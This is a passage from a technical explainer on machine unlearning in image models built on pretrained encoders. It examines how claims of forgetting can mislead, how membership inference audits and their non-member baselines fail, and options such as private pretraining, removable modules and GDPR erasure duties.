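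Xin and colleagues also found that task models with longer outputs tended to leak more about pretraining data, and TMI did best on the task with the most labels. The clinic's app has two labels whose probabilities add up to 1, so each answer gives an attacker only one number, which would probably reveal little about P. The company can run the test far more easily because it has the encoder and the pretraining images, and could train smaller versions of the encoder with and without some of those images.

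## How can a report of forgetting be misread, and how can it be checked?

Few people can train copies of an encoder to check a deletion for themselves, so a patient or a regulator usually has only a report that the unlearned model matches the retrained one, or that a membership attack does no better than guessing. Both can be true of a model whose encoder learned from the deleted images. It is also easy to conclude wrongly that a model has not forgotten a deleted image because it still labels the image correctly. A model that never trained on the image might label it correctly too.

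### "It matches the retrained model"

The meaning of a match between an unlearned model and a retrained one depends on the weights from which retraining started. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) tested unlearning on ImageNet-1K, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, by removing 100 or more classes at a time. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, so its retrained reference had never used a photograph from the removed classes. Their other two networks, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from, so their references had probably learned from the removed photographs before retraining began. A method could match all three references equally well, but only the ResNet-50 reference would be a model that had never used those photographs.

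It also matters which properties match. Most reports compare accuracy, but Kim and colleagues also compared features, using centred kernel alignment. This measure builds a table for each model of how similar the features of every pair of images are, then compares the two tables. A score of 100 means the tables have the same pattern. Rotating all of a model's features does not change the score, which is useful because a rotation need not change any predictions.

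The table shows results for the ResNet-50 after the removal of 100 random classes. The last two columns use CUB, a separate set of bird photographs. For the final column, Kim and colleagues stored the features of 80% of the photographs and labelled each remaining one by a vote among the five stored photographs with the closest features.

| | Removed classes, % correct | Remaining classes, % correct | Similarity to the reference's bird features | Birds, % correct |
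|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 80.1 | 82.1 | 43.4 |
| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100 | 36.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 43.3 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 39.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 10.4 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forgotten image the most likely label among the remaining classes. It worked well judged by the first two columns, but the resulting model's features were hardly closer to the reference's than the original model's had been, and it recognised birds as well as before. Gradient ascent, which raises the error on the forget set, changed the features but ruined them. None of the nine methods Kim and colleagues tested produced features more similar to the reference's than to the original model's.

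They traced this to the last layer. When they let the methods change only that layer, accuracy and features were about the same as when the methods could change the whole network. Editing the last layer is the easiest way to get the right accuracy, so training tends to stop there.

Removing random classes is also a fairly weak test, because a network learns similar features from the other 900 classes. The original model and the reference had a similarity of 88 before any unlearning. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the 100 to 300 classes most like those in a second dataset, such as the birds. As they removed more classes, pseudo-labelling and DUCK continued to match the reference's accuracy, but their features became less similar to the reference's.

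These comparisons are informative because the ResNet-50 reference has its own encoder. If the clinic compared its app with a reference built on the same frozen encoder, the similarity would be 100 before and after unlearning, whatever data the encoder was trained on.

### "The attack is at chance"

Laguna and colleagues' attack scored close to 50 even though the encoder had trained on every deleted image, so a reader needs to know whether an attack tested pretraining membership or task membership, and which images served as non-members. The score may also be close to 50 because the attack doesn't work on that kind of model.

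Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from scratch and fine-tuned another, pretrained on ImageNet, on the same dataset. They then ran membership inference attacks on both, with CIFAR-100 training images as the members. Neither model had undergone unlearning. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

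| Attack | Trained from scratch, % right | Pretrained and fine-tuned, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the model's confidence | 82.2 | 58.2 |
| Quantile (a separate threshold for each image) | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| RMIA, Zarifzadeh and colleagues' ratio attack | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| Classifier trained on shadow models | 62.3 | 50.1 |

The last attack did no better than chance on images the fine-tuned model had trained on. If a developer had used it to check an unlearning method on that model, the method would have appeared to produce perfect forgetting even if it had done nothing. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller training steps used in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network also overfitted less. It was 19 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, compared with 38 points for the network trained from scratch. Attacks generally did better where this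 gap was wider.

These figures measure how well fine-tuning hides its own training data, which is a question of task membership. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the ImageNet images used for pretraining had become harder to detect.

An attack needs a positive control, a case in which it should succeed. Chen and colleagues' "fixed-data audit" provides one by running an attack on the same forget set in two models, one that trained on it and one retrained without it. With a forget set of 10% of CIFAR-100, the best attack was right 89.2% of the time. Merlin, an attack that adds small changes to an image and measures whether the model's error rises, was right 50.5% of the time. A score near 50% after unlearning would therefore be evidence of forgetting if it came from the best attack, but not if it came from Merlin.

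The choice of attack can change which unlearning method looks better. Chen and colleagues compared two methods, SalUn and SFRon, by how closely each matched the retrained model under attack. The stronger attacks mostly favoured SFRon, except when the forget set was half the data, but some of the weaker attacks favoured SalUn.

Removing whole classes creates a different problem. The attack that Kim and colleagues used classified 99% of the forgotten images as unseen after pseudo-labelling, which had barely altered the features, and 98% after gradient ascent, which had severely damaged them. The attack relies on the model's confidence, so every photograph of a horse looks unseen once the last layer stops giving any confidence to "horse".

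### "It no longer predicts the class"

A model that never outputs "horse" may still have features that separate horses from everything else. An auditor can check this by discarding the classification head and training a new linear one on the frozen features, using labelled images that include the forgotten classes.

In *SCOPE*, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test on images and voice recordings. In the hardest setting, they removed 20 classes from each dataset and then fitted a linear classifier to tell those 20 apart, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

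| | CIFAR-100 objects | Tiny ImageNet objects | VGGFace2 faces | VCTK voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0% | 88.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Retrained without the 20 classes | 76.5% | 68.1% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| DELETE | 99.0% | 85.7% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| SCOPE | 3.8% | 20.8% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the new classifier separated the 20 classes almost perfectly, even though DELETE had passed the usual tests. The unlearned model's own head almost never predicted the forgotten labels, and a membership attack flagged none of the forgotten images.

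The second row shows why that does not prove that the model remembers them. A network that had never trained on the 20 people could still tell their faces apart about 90% of the time, because it had learned how faces differ from other people's photos. The evidence against DELETE is the excess over the retrained network, 22.5 percentage points for CIFAR-100. For voices, the original and retrained networks are less than two points apart, so the test could hardly detect a failure to forget.

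SCOPE, which Cai and colleagues designed to pass this test, edits the features after the encoder has produced them:

new features = z − g(z) · QQᵀz

Here z is the list of features, and QQᵀz is its component along certain directions, mainly those that distinguish the forgotten classes from one another. The gate g(z) is close to 1 if the head's highest score is for a forgotten class and close to 0 otherwise. Without the gate, the method would remove the same directions from every input's features and damage the remaining classes, which rely on many of them. Cai and colleagues prove a lower bound on this damage for any fixed linear edit that removes the differences between the forgotten classes. In their tests, adding the gate recovered up to 32.7 points of accuracy on the remaining classes.

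SCOPE scores far below the retrained network by design, because Cai and colleagues want the classes to be unrecoverable from the features, a stricter aim than matching a model that never saw them. But SCOPE leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the encoder can skip the subtraction. Its low scores therefore apply only to the features the finished system uses, and the encoder itself may have kept all its information about the classes.

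Both studies test for information about whole classes, so neither can show whether one photograph was in P. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing a single image is unlikely to change their measures noticeably. The company's encoder could distinguish healing scars from infected ones equally well whether or not it had trained on Lapine's pictures.

### "It still classifies the image, so it has not forgotten"

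The retrained skin-lesion model described earlier labelled about 75% of the forgotten lesions correctly without having trained on them. If the clinic deletes a scar photograph and the app still labels it "healing normally", that is probably because the scar looks like others that are healing normally. Forcing the app to mislabel the photograph would make it worse than a retrained app, and could reveal that someone had asked for the photograph to be deleted.

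Evidence that an encoder remembers an image has to involve something it could have learned only from that image. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) describes a test for this in self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels. The researchers train two encoders in the same way, one on image set A and the other on image set B, with no overlap between the sets. They take a part of an image from A that doesn't show the main object, such as the background around a black swan, and test whether the object can be inferred from an encoder's features for that part.

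If both encoders link the background to a swan, they have probably learned that swans are usually on water, which *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* calls correlation. If only the encoder trained on A makes the link, it has memorised that particular picture. In the scar photograph, the background might include an unusual blanket at the edge of the frame. If an encoder links the blanket alone to surgical scars, and a similar encoder trained without the photograph does not, the first encoder has probably kept something specific to that photograph.

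### Looking for overlap

The most direct way to check a report of forgetting is to find out whether the forget set was in P, starting with the encoder's documentation. The documentation would have been enough to show this for Tiny ImageNet with an ImageNet encoder, or for anyone testing DINOv2 or DINOv3 on ImageNet, since Meta states that both models trained on ImageNet images.

Documentation often names only a source, though. DINOv3 trained on public Instagram posts, so people who post there can tell that their pictures could be in P, but not whether they are. OpenAI has disclosed that it collected CLIP's images from the internet using 500,000 popular keywords, but *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) notes that the company has not released the dataset. Researchers who need certainty can choose an encoder with public training data. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025)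 built a model that answers questions about images on an OpenCLIP encoder because its training images could be looked up in LAION-2B.

Miyamoto and colleagues used MD5 hashes to confirm that their non-members, images from a web collection called COYO-700M, were not in the training data. An MD5 hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so the search is fast even for billions of images. But resizing a picture or saving it again changes the hash completely, so a hash search would have found no overlap between ImageNet and the 64-pixel copies in Tiny ImageNet. LAION also comes from the web, so it may contain resized copies of some of the COYO-700M images, which a hash search would have missed.

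Searching by features can find such copies. The searcher runs both sets of images through an encoder, finds the closest matches for each image, and inspects those above a chosen similarity. A low cut-off brings in different photographs of the same landmark, and a high one misses heavily cropped copies, so the searcher has to look at examples near the cut-off. OpenAI's researchers used a near-duplicate detector to compare CLIP's pretraining data with 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed the measured accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This is reassuring about CLIP's test scores, but a person asking for deletion would care about the matches, however little they affected accuracy.

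### Testing the encoder directly

If P is secret, the remaining option is a membership attack on the encoder. Liu, Jia and colleagues proposed the first such attack for encoders trained by contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes the one used to train CLIP. Many of these methods make several altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the encoder to give them similar features. An overfitted encoder gives more similar features to versions of a training image than to versions of other images.

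The attack makes ten altered versions of an image and compares the encoder's features for every pair, which gives 45 similarity scores. A classifier then uses those scores to predict whether the image was in the encoder's pretraining data. To train the classifier, the attacker pretrains a separate "shadow" encoder on images whose membership is known. One version of the attack was 88.7% to 96.5% accurate on encoders that Liu, Jia and colleagues had pretrained on Tiny ImageNet, depending on how much the attacker knew about the training. Attacks designed for classifiers were about as accurate as guessing on the same encoders, because they use a single list of features, which doesn't show whether the encoder has overfitted.

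Liu, Jia and colleagues then tried the attack on CLIP, where it was right 66% to 75% of the time. They conclude that CLIP has overfitted to its training images. This accuracy is much weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which images CLIP was trained on. The researchers counted as members 1,000 pictures from Google or Flickr that CLIP might have trained on. For images that were certainly not in P, they joined 2,000 more pictures from the same source in side-by-side pairs.

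Joining two pictures changes the image's content as well as its membership. If one crop of a joined image shows mostly a clock and another mostly a bus, almost any encoder will give them less similar features than two crops of a picture of one clock. The attack predicts "non-member" when similarities are low, so it could do well here even if CLIP had trained on none of the pictures.

### Attacks that detect the dataset

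This problem is widespread in tests on large models, because researchers rarely have images or text that the developer randomly held back from training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight datasets used to evaluate membership inference attacks in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. For each dataset, they built a "blind" attack that tries to separate members from non-members without using any model. On all eight, the blind attack beat the best published attack that used a model.

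In WikiMIA, for example, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events after 2022. At a 5% false positive rate, a simple classifier based on word counts found 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack found 43.2%.

LAION-MI, a dataset of images with captions, is harder to fault. Its creators took non-members from a multilingual part of LAION, translated the captions into English and selected examples that were similar to members on average. Using only the captions, Das and colleagues still identified 8.9% of the members at a 1% false positive rate, while the best published attack identified 2.5% at the same rate. Some characters, including two Russian letters, were much more common in the members' captions, perhaps because the translation program never produced them. *FiMMIA* (2025), which ran its own check for such differences,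 describes LAION-MI as mostly unaffected. The two findings may be compatible, because groups that are similar on average can still differ in a few unusual examples, which are the ones an attack finds when it allows few false positives.

Miyamoto and colleagues found the same fault in a test set for models that combine images and text. Its non-members were newer photographs. A linear classifier on DINOv2 features separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.949 without querying the model under test, while the best published attack on that benchmark had reached 0.82. The researchers then built a better-matched test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of three training stages. For images used to pretrain the OpenCLIP encoder, ten attacks on the finished model scored between 0.450 and 0.526.

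This is the nearest thing to a test of pretraining membership through a finished model with a large encoder, but its negative result is limited. The attacks use only the model's word probabilities and, unlike TMI, don't compare the model with others trained without the image. They did equally badly on images from the last stage of training, where membership should be easiest to detect, so they may be insensitive. One score for the middle stage was 0.407, which is too far from 0.5 to be chance with 2,000 images. Reversing that attack's guesses would give 0.593. DINOv2 features alone reached 0.583 on the same images, so the likely cause is a remaining difference between the two groups.

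Good non-members are still scarce in more recent research. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) tests encoders trained on heart recordings. When an encoder has trained on nearly everyone in a dataset, the paper takes non-members from several other datasets and argues that mixing them removes cues specific to any one source. But the members still share a source, and an attack could learn to recognise its equipment or its patients.

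As a control, *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the whole test on a second model that trained on none of the data being tested, keeping the same "member" and "non-member" labels. Any success against the second model must come from differences between the groups. If an attack were right 72% of the time on CLIP and 68% on an encoder that could not have trained on the pictures (both figures are invented), only the extra four points would suggest membership. Repeating Liu, Jia and colleagues' test on CLIP with this control would take little effort.

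### Designs that keep the two memberships apart

A researcher who controls the training can avoid most of these problems. The simplest way is to pretrain the encoder on images that are not in T, as Laguna and colleagues did in their control experiment.

Researchers can use invented data to achieve the same separation with an encoder that somebody else trained. TOFU, a benchmark for language models, consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, use an unlearning method to remove some, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. No model that predates the benchmark can have had these authors in its pretraining data, but later models may have trained on the published benchmark. For images, researchers can use new photographs that they take after the encoder's release and don't put online.

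Both designs show whether a method can remove task data. Neither can show what an encoder keeps from images in P, because they make sure that there are none. That requires paired encoders, one pretrained with the forget set and one without it, but otherwise trained in the same way. Fitting heads with and without the forget set on each encoder gives four models. Suppose an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members flags these shares of the forget set (the numbers are invented):

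| | Head trained on the forget set | Head after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretrained with the forget set | 30% | 21% |
| Encoder pretrained without it | 12% | 1% |

The bottom row shows that unlearning removed the traces of task training that the attack could detect. The right-hand column shows that the encoder accounts for the remaining 20 points. Someone who compared the 21% only with the result for a retrained head on the same encoder would find no difference and conclude that unlearning had succeeded.

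One pair of encoders may not be enough, since two pretraining runs differ by chance even on the same data. TMI addresses this by using many encoders, each pretrained on a random half of the images. A university group can do this at the scale of Tiny ImageNet, but for an encoder like DINOv3, even a single pair would mean repeating the whole pretraining run.

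## Can the influence of pretraining images be removed as well?

The company can remove a photograph's influence from its encoder by pretraining the encoder again without the photograph. The clinic must then recompute its features and refit its head, and everyone with a copy of the old encoder must delete it. A system that searches a memory, such as the one described by Laguna and colleagues, needs a new key for every stored image. Anyone who fine-tuned or distilled the old encoder must do so again with the new one.

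Skipping any of these steps leaves some of the influence in place. Suppose the clinic in the one-feature example installs the retrained encoder but keeps its old head. The weight stays at 0.5 instead of becoming 0.512. The predictions hardly differ, but the old weight was fitted using features that the photograph helped to shape. In a real network the predictions could be much worse, because two pretraining runs may arrange their features quite differently.

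If the company's new encoder meets a certified-removal guarantee, so does any head that the clinic later fits to it without using the photograph, because a calculation that doesn't use the photograph can't add information about it. Differential privacy researchers call this rule post-processing. The rule doesn't cover heads that the clinic fitted to the old encoder.

Approximate unlearning has no such protection, and the best evidence on how later fine-tuning affects it comes from language models. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied two unlearning methods to a language model and then fine-tuned the model on school maths problems or news articles. This ordinary fine-tuning weakened the unlearning. A clinic that fine-tuned an unlearned encoder on wound photographs might likewise bring back some of what the company had suppressed,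 but nobody appears to have published a test of this on image encoders.

### A proof for topic models

Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks* that a developer can remove pretraining data from a two-stage model without retraining it. Their proof is for topic models, which are much simpler than image encoders.

A topic model ignores the order of words and treats each document as a mixture of topics, such as sport and politics. Pretraining on unlabelled documents produces a matrix A with a row for each of n words and a column for each of r topics. Each column lists how likely each word is in that topic. To classify documents, the developer fits a linear head w, which gives each topic a weight. A document with word counts x then gets the score

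xᵀAw.

So A has the role of the encoder φ, and xᵀA is the document's list of features.

To learn A, the developer first counts how often each pair of words occurs in the same document. The algorithm assumes that every topic has an "anchor word", which occurs in that topic with at least some minimum probability and never in any other. "Goalkeeper" might be one for sport. The algorithm finds the anchor words, describes every other word as a mixture of them, and rescales the mixing proportions to get A.

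To unlearn some documents, the developer subtracts their word pairs from the counts, much as the clinic subtracted an image from S and G. The anchor words stay the same. The developer then updates each word's mixing proportions with a Newton step and adds random noise to hide the small error that remains. The time this takes depends on the number of deleted documents and the size of the model, but not on the size of the original corpus. But the developer must have kept the pair counts and mixing proportions from pretraining.

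Unlearning succeeds if it meets two conditions. First, the result must be (ε, δ)-close to what the developer would get by retraining without the deleted documents and then running the unlearning algorithm with nothing to delete. The empty run gives the retrained model the same kind of noise. This closeness must hold for at least 90% of the training sets that the source of documents could produce. Second, the model's expected error must stay within 0.01 of the lowest possible, even if an adversary chooses the deleted documents. The deletion capacity is the largest number of documents a developer can delete while meeting both conditions.

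For the pretrained model, with m training documents, Wei and colleagues prove a capacity of at least

c · m / (r²√(rn)),

where c depends on ε, δ and the source of the documents. With a million documents, 10 topics and 1,000 words, this comes to 100c.

### Why it matters what the developer releases

Wei and colleagues then add the head and consider two ways to release the result. If the developer publishes A and w separately, anyone can examine A, so the developer has to unlearn the documents from A and then refit w. The guarantee for A extends to the new head by post-processing. Each refit requires the task data, and repeated requests add more noise to A.

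Alternatively, the developer publishes only the product B = Aw, which has one number per word, and never gives anyone access to A's own output. In this setting the algorithm works out what A and w would be without the documents, then looks for a replacement head v such that the old A times v gives the same product. It adds noise to v and leaves A unchanged. The capacity is at least

c′ · mq / (r√(rn)),

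where q is the probability of the rarest topic that the task uses, and c′ also depends on the task. If the task separates sport from politics, and the rarer of the two has a probability of 0.2, the same corpus gives 200c′. Apart from the constants, that is twice as many deletions as before. Deletions disturb rare topics most, and errors in topics that the task ignores hardly affect B.

At one step in this argument, Wei and colleagues write that any change to A has an equivalent change to w, but this isn't always true, because A has more rows than columns. In an invented example with two words and one topic, the old A is (0.5, 0.5), retraining would give (0.6, 0.4), and the head is 1 in both cases. Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by a single number v can't give (0.6, 0.4). The algorithm picks the v that comes closest, which is 1, and adding noise to v still leaves B's two entries equal. Someone who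 knew both versions of A could therefore tell from B which one the developer had used. The guarantee seems safer for the replacement head than for the product B.

The old A also stays on the developer's computer, so this method doesn't meet the stricter standard that Neel and colleagues apply to everything a developer saves.

Wei and colleagues consider it unrealistic to release A and w separately because they see little use for one without the other. However, image encoders are often released on their own. Anyone can download CLIP or DINOv3, and people do so to fit their own heads. If an encoder is public, changing the clinic's head can't hide what the encoder learned. The second setting is closer to that of a company that keeps its encoder secret and offers only a finished classifier. Unlike the clinic, that company would also have the pretraining statistics the algorithm needs.

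Even then, the proof wouldn't carry over to a deep image encoder. A topic model's word-pair counts contain all the information the algorithm uses from the documents, and nobody knows of a comparable summary for the images used to train a deep network. The Newton steps work because each word's mixing proportions solve a simple least-squares problem, whereas a deep network's training error has no such structure. A linear head can be merged with A into a short list of numbers, but it can't be merged with all the layers of a vision transformer. Wei and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the simplicity of topic models.

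### Editing an image encoder

Without a proof, researchers can still try to edit an image encoder and compare it with a retrained one. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Alignment Calibration*. They pretrained encoders on CIFAR-10 with two contrastive methods, MoCo and SimCLR, and then removed 10% of the individual images, chosen at random.

Alignment Calibration continues the contrastive training on the retained images and partly reverses it on the forget set, by making altered versions of the same forgotten image less similar. Another term keeps the features spread out, so that the encoder stays useful. Afterwards, Wang and colleagues fitted new linear heads to CIFAR-10's labels. These are the results for MoCo:

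| | Retrained encoder | Alignment Calibration | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images, % correct | 87.8 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Forgotten images, % correct | 88.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Score of an attack on the encoder | 49.7 | 50.3 | 45.0 |
| Score of an attack on encoder and head together | 34.4 | 31.5 | 28.5 |
| Minutes needed | 109 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

For the attacks, a score closer to the retrained encoder's is better. Gradient ascent hardly changed how similar the versions of forgotten images were, so its column roughly approximates the original encoder's scores. By that comparison, Alignment Calibration closed the gap to retraining on the encoder attack, but closed only about half the gap on the attack through the head. These figures are all averages over thousands of images, so a few well-memorised photographs could remain without changing them much. The heads were also new, so the experiment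 doesn't show what happens if a clinic keeps its old one.

Wang and colleagues also considered how an image's owner could check for unlearning, by querying the encoder before and after and measuring whether versions of the image became less similar. But when they retrained an encoder without 4,500 images, the similarity fell by only 0.025 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.081. The owner of a single photograph could easily see no drop and wrongly conclude that the company had done nothing.

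To make the change easier to see, Alignment Calibration also makes the features of different forgotten images more similar to one another. An owner of several images can see this by comparing those features. This is evidence that the company ran the method, but it isn't evidence that the images' influence is gone, because the method is designed to produce that similarity.

Wang and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained on about 120,000 captioned photographs. Before unlearning, the similarity between the forgotten images and their captions was 62.1 on a scale where 100 is identical. It was 49.8 after retraining and 51.2 after Alignment Calibration. They did not build a task model on this encoder.

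Later research on CLIP mostly removes groups of images or whole concepts. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) adapts Alignment Calibration to remove concepts such as "dog". *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) removes a subgroup of images and then restores the model's other abilities, without using CLIP's pretraining data. *ICED* (2026) removes one subgroup from each of 17 broad ImageNet categories. Researchers outside OpenAI can't compare such edits of the original CLIP with a model retrained without the removed data, because they don't have the original pretraining data.

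*RAZOR* (2026) comes closer to a request like Lapine's. It removes the identities of particular people from an OpenCLIP model, using forget and retain sets from LAION-400M, the collection that model was trained on. But a model can stop recognising a person and still contain traces of that person's photographs. Removing the concept of a surgical scar would be worse, since it would damage the clinic's app without showing that the influence of any one photograph was gone.

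Removing a narrow concept is also difficult. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) tried to make CLIP forget fine-grained categories. On pet photographs that the unlearning had not used, nearly all the methods removed the categories poorly. The exceptions were methods based on gradient ascent, which badly damaged CLIP's recognition of the categories it was supposed to keep.

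*Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) fits a task model after changing the encoder, but its aim is to make the encoder more accurate. It unlearns pairs in which the caption doesn't match the image, then tests the result with a linear head on the frozen encoder. Success in that test doesn't show that the encoder has forgotten the images.

### Pretraining with differential privacy

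A company could instead limit every image's influence from the start. The standard method, DP-SGD, caps how much each example can change the weights in a training step and adds random noise to the total. This guarantee covers pretraining membership for everyone in P, including people who never make a request. The noise also hides useful information, which makes the model less accurate.

Private training greatly reduces accuracy when the training set is small. According to *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), the record for private training on ImageNet alone at ε = 8 is still about 39%, the figure given earlier. Ordinary training can reach 88%. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) reports a new training method that raised accuracy at the same ε from 24.6% to 27.3% with everything else unchanged, still well below the record.

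More data helps. Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, pretrained an encoder called DP-Cap on 233 million captioned images from LAION-2B, with ε = 8. The model learned to write each image's caption. Each training step used about 1.3 million examples, so the noise was small compared with the total. Sander and colleagues then fitted linear heads, without privacy, and compared them with heads on an encoder that they had trained on the same images without privacy:

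| Task | Encoder without privacy | DP-Cap, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.5% | 63.4% |
| Places-365 (types of scene) | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 63.9% | 44.5% |

The accuracy lost to privacy ranges from about 4 percentage points for scenes to 19 for species, which often differ only in small details. The loss is also larger when the task has few labelled images. With ten labelled images per ImageNet class, accuracy was 57.9% without privacy, 31.8% at ε = 8 and 19.9% at ε = 1. A clinic with a few hundred wound photographs might therefore lose more accuracy than the 4 to 19 points measured on full datasets.

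An ε of 8 gives a weak formal guarantee. It allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, so the earlier formula for the share of members an attack can find sets no limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Attacks usually do far worse than the theory allows, and the direct attack mentioned earlier had an AUC of only 0.5 at this ε. Sander and colleagues first removed near-duplicates from the collection. Without this step, the guarantee would be weaker, because it weakens with each extra copy of a photograph.

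CLIP's training method doesn't work with standard DP-SGD. Its training error compares each image with the other captions in the batch, so the developer can't isolate and cap one example's contribution. Sander and colleagues chose captioning partly to avoid this problem, and *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026) addresses it directly.

Private pretraining can reduce performance less for medical images. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) pretrained one network on 153,255 chest X-rays with differential privacy (ε = 7.93) and another on the same X-rays without it. They fine-tuned both, along with DINOv3 and a network pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise five findings in X-rays from five other datasets. The scores below are AUCs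 multiplied by 100 and measure how well a model recognises the findings, not how well an attack works.

| Pretraining | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning, ε at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, without privacy | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| Chest X-rays, ε = 7.93 | 84.4 | 77.2 |
| DINOv3 | 85.7 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet | 84.6 | 66.8 |

Private pretraining lowered accuracy by 2.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by about 5 with private fine-tuning. The privately pretrained network still did better than DINOv3 when fine-tuning was private. With ordinary fine-tuning, DINOv3 was slightly more accurate, so a hospital that only wants to be able to delete its own images might prefer it, but the people whose pictures trained DINOv3 would have no guarantee.

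For an X-ray that is in both datasets, the two private stages together give a total ε of at most 8.93, by the composition theorem. A patient with several X-rays would have less protection.

Language models show a similar trade-off. *VaultGemma* (2025) pretrained a language model with differential privacy from the beginning and detected no memorised training text in its output, but reports that the model is still less useful than comparable models trained without differential privacy.

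### Modules that a developer can take out

Differential privacy limits everyone's influence a little, whereas a modular design keeps each data owner's influence in a separate part of the model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a modular language model, starting with a base model trained on public text. Each data owner then copies some of the base model's layers and trains the copy on private data while the base stays frozen. The finished model combines the base with all the owners' modules, and a router selects which modules process each piece of text.

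The developer removes an owner's data by deleting that owner's module and its entry in the router. The other modules never trained on the data, so the remaining model is the one the developer would have built without that owner. The removal is therefore exact and takes no retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its other abilities hardly changed.

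The separation lowers accuracy somewhat. In a test with four datasets, the modular model averaged 47.8 across a range of benchmarks, while a model trained on all the same data together averaged 51.5 with about twice as much computing. The public base alone scored 36.9.

An optional training step weakens the guarantee. To improve the router, the developer can choose public documents that resemble each owner's private data and use them to adjust all the router's entries together. If an owner later withdraws, the remaining entries still reflect documents chosen for their resemblance to that owner's data. Strict removal would require repeating the step without those documents. Shi and colleagues' model scored 46.7 without the step, about one point lower than with it.

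Modules also only allow data to be removed in large pieces. To delete a single document, an owner has to retrain the whole module, which in FlexOlmo means training on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) again. That is still much less than the trillion tokens used to train the base model.

A company could build an image encoder the same way, with one module for each hospital or picture agency that supplied images. Each supplier could then withdraw completely from the pretraining data, provided that the shared base was not trained on copies of its images. Shi and colleagues kept their private datasets separate from the public text for this reason. Lapine's photographs reached LAION-5B through a general web crawl. In a modular encoder, such a crawl would most likely train the base, which nobody can remove.

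## What does data protection law ask of those who build on someone else's encoder?

Papers on unlearning often cite the European Union's right to erasure as a reason to delete data from models. If a patient asks the clinic to erase a scar photograph, removing it from the task data and refitting the head would probably meet the clinic's duty for the data it collected itself. Whether the clinic must also act on the company's encoder depends largely on whether the encoder contains personal data, which European regulators want to judge model by model.

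### The right to erasure

The right to erasure comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to any information about an identifiable person. People can require a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, to erase it "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. The Agencia Tributaria's *Right of deletion*, the Spanish tax agency's copy of the article, lists these three first: the controller no longer needs the data for the original purpose, the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other legal basis, or the person objects. Unlawful processing is another ground.

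Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists exceptions to this right, including freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, scientific research and legal claims. A clinic legally required to keep medical records could therefore refuse to erase the photograph from the patient's file, but it would have more trouble using that reason to keep the photograph in the app's training data.

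### Who has to answer a request

When one firm trains an encoder and another fits a head to it, each may be the controller for its own stage. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, allows for both this arrangement and joint controllers in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It tells authorities to work out the roles from the facts of each case. The company decided what to crawl and why, without the clinic's involvement, so the company would ordinarily answer for the pretraining data P and the clinic for the task data T. If they had planned the pretraining together, they might share responsibility for P.

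France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives a similar example in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026). When a system searches a collection of documents, whoever added the collection is responsible for requests about it, which may be the system's supplier or a third party. By the same logic, a clinic that stores its photographs in a searchable memory on top of φ would be responsible for requests about that memory.

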